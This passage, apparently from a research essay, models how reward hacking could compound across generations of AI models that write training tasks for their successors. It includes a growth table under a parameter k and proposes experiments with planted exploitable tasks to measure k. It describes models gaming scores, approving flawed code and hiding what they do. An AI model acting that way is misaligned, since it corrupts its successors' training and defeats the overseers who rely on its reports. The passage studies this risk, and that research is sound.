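If the first model games 2 percent of its attempts and n is also 2 percentage points, the result depends almost entirely on k.

| Generation | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 14.9% |

When k is 0.5, the rate levels off at 4 percent, a nuisance that wastes computing time and somewhat reduces trust in the results. When k is 1.2, the rate keeps climbing until the company changes something. Hu and colleagues' ratio for tricks that spread between agents has a similar threshold at 1, but their agents copied from examples, whereas here the gaming would pass through training.

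Audits, human review and fresh training data should lower k. But a model that games its training more may write more exploitable tasks and approve more flawed code, which would raise k. There seems to be no published measurement of k, and a value below 1 today might not hold for a much more capable model, since k could change as models get better at research and at hiding what they do.

A company could estimate k by training two lines of models. In one, the researchers would plant exploitable tasks in the first model's training until the model gamed 20 percent of its research attempts. In the other, they would leave those tasks out, and the first model might game 2 percent. Each model would then produce training tasks for the next in its line, under the same checks. Because n is the same in both lines, the 18-point difference should shrink to 9 in the next generation if k is 0.5, or grow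 to about 22 if k is 1.2. With 500 research attempts per model, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so one generation would be enough to tell these two cases apart. The researchers would have to keep both lines away from real products and measure gaming with tests that no loop had used.

People who fear a catastrophe from ratchets should worry much less if the difference shrank over several generations of models, including more capable ones. They should also be reassured if human reviewers found nearly all the planted flaws before training began. People who think these loops are manageable should change their minds if the difference grew, or if a company traced a fault in a released model to a gaming edit by its predecessor.

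Researchers could run a cheaper test on existing models that have similar skill but differ in how often they game scores. Each model would review the same set of training tasks, some with planted flaws. If the models that game scores more often also let more flaws through, that would be the first direct evidence for the last step of the argument.
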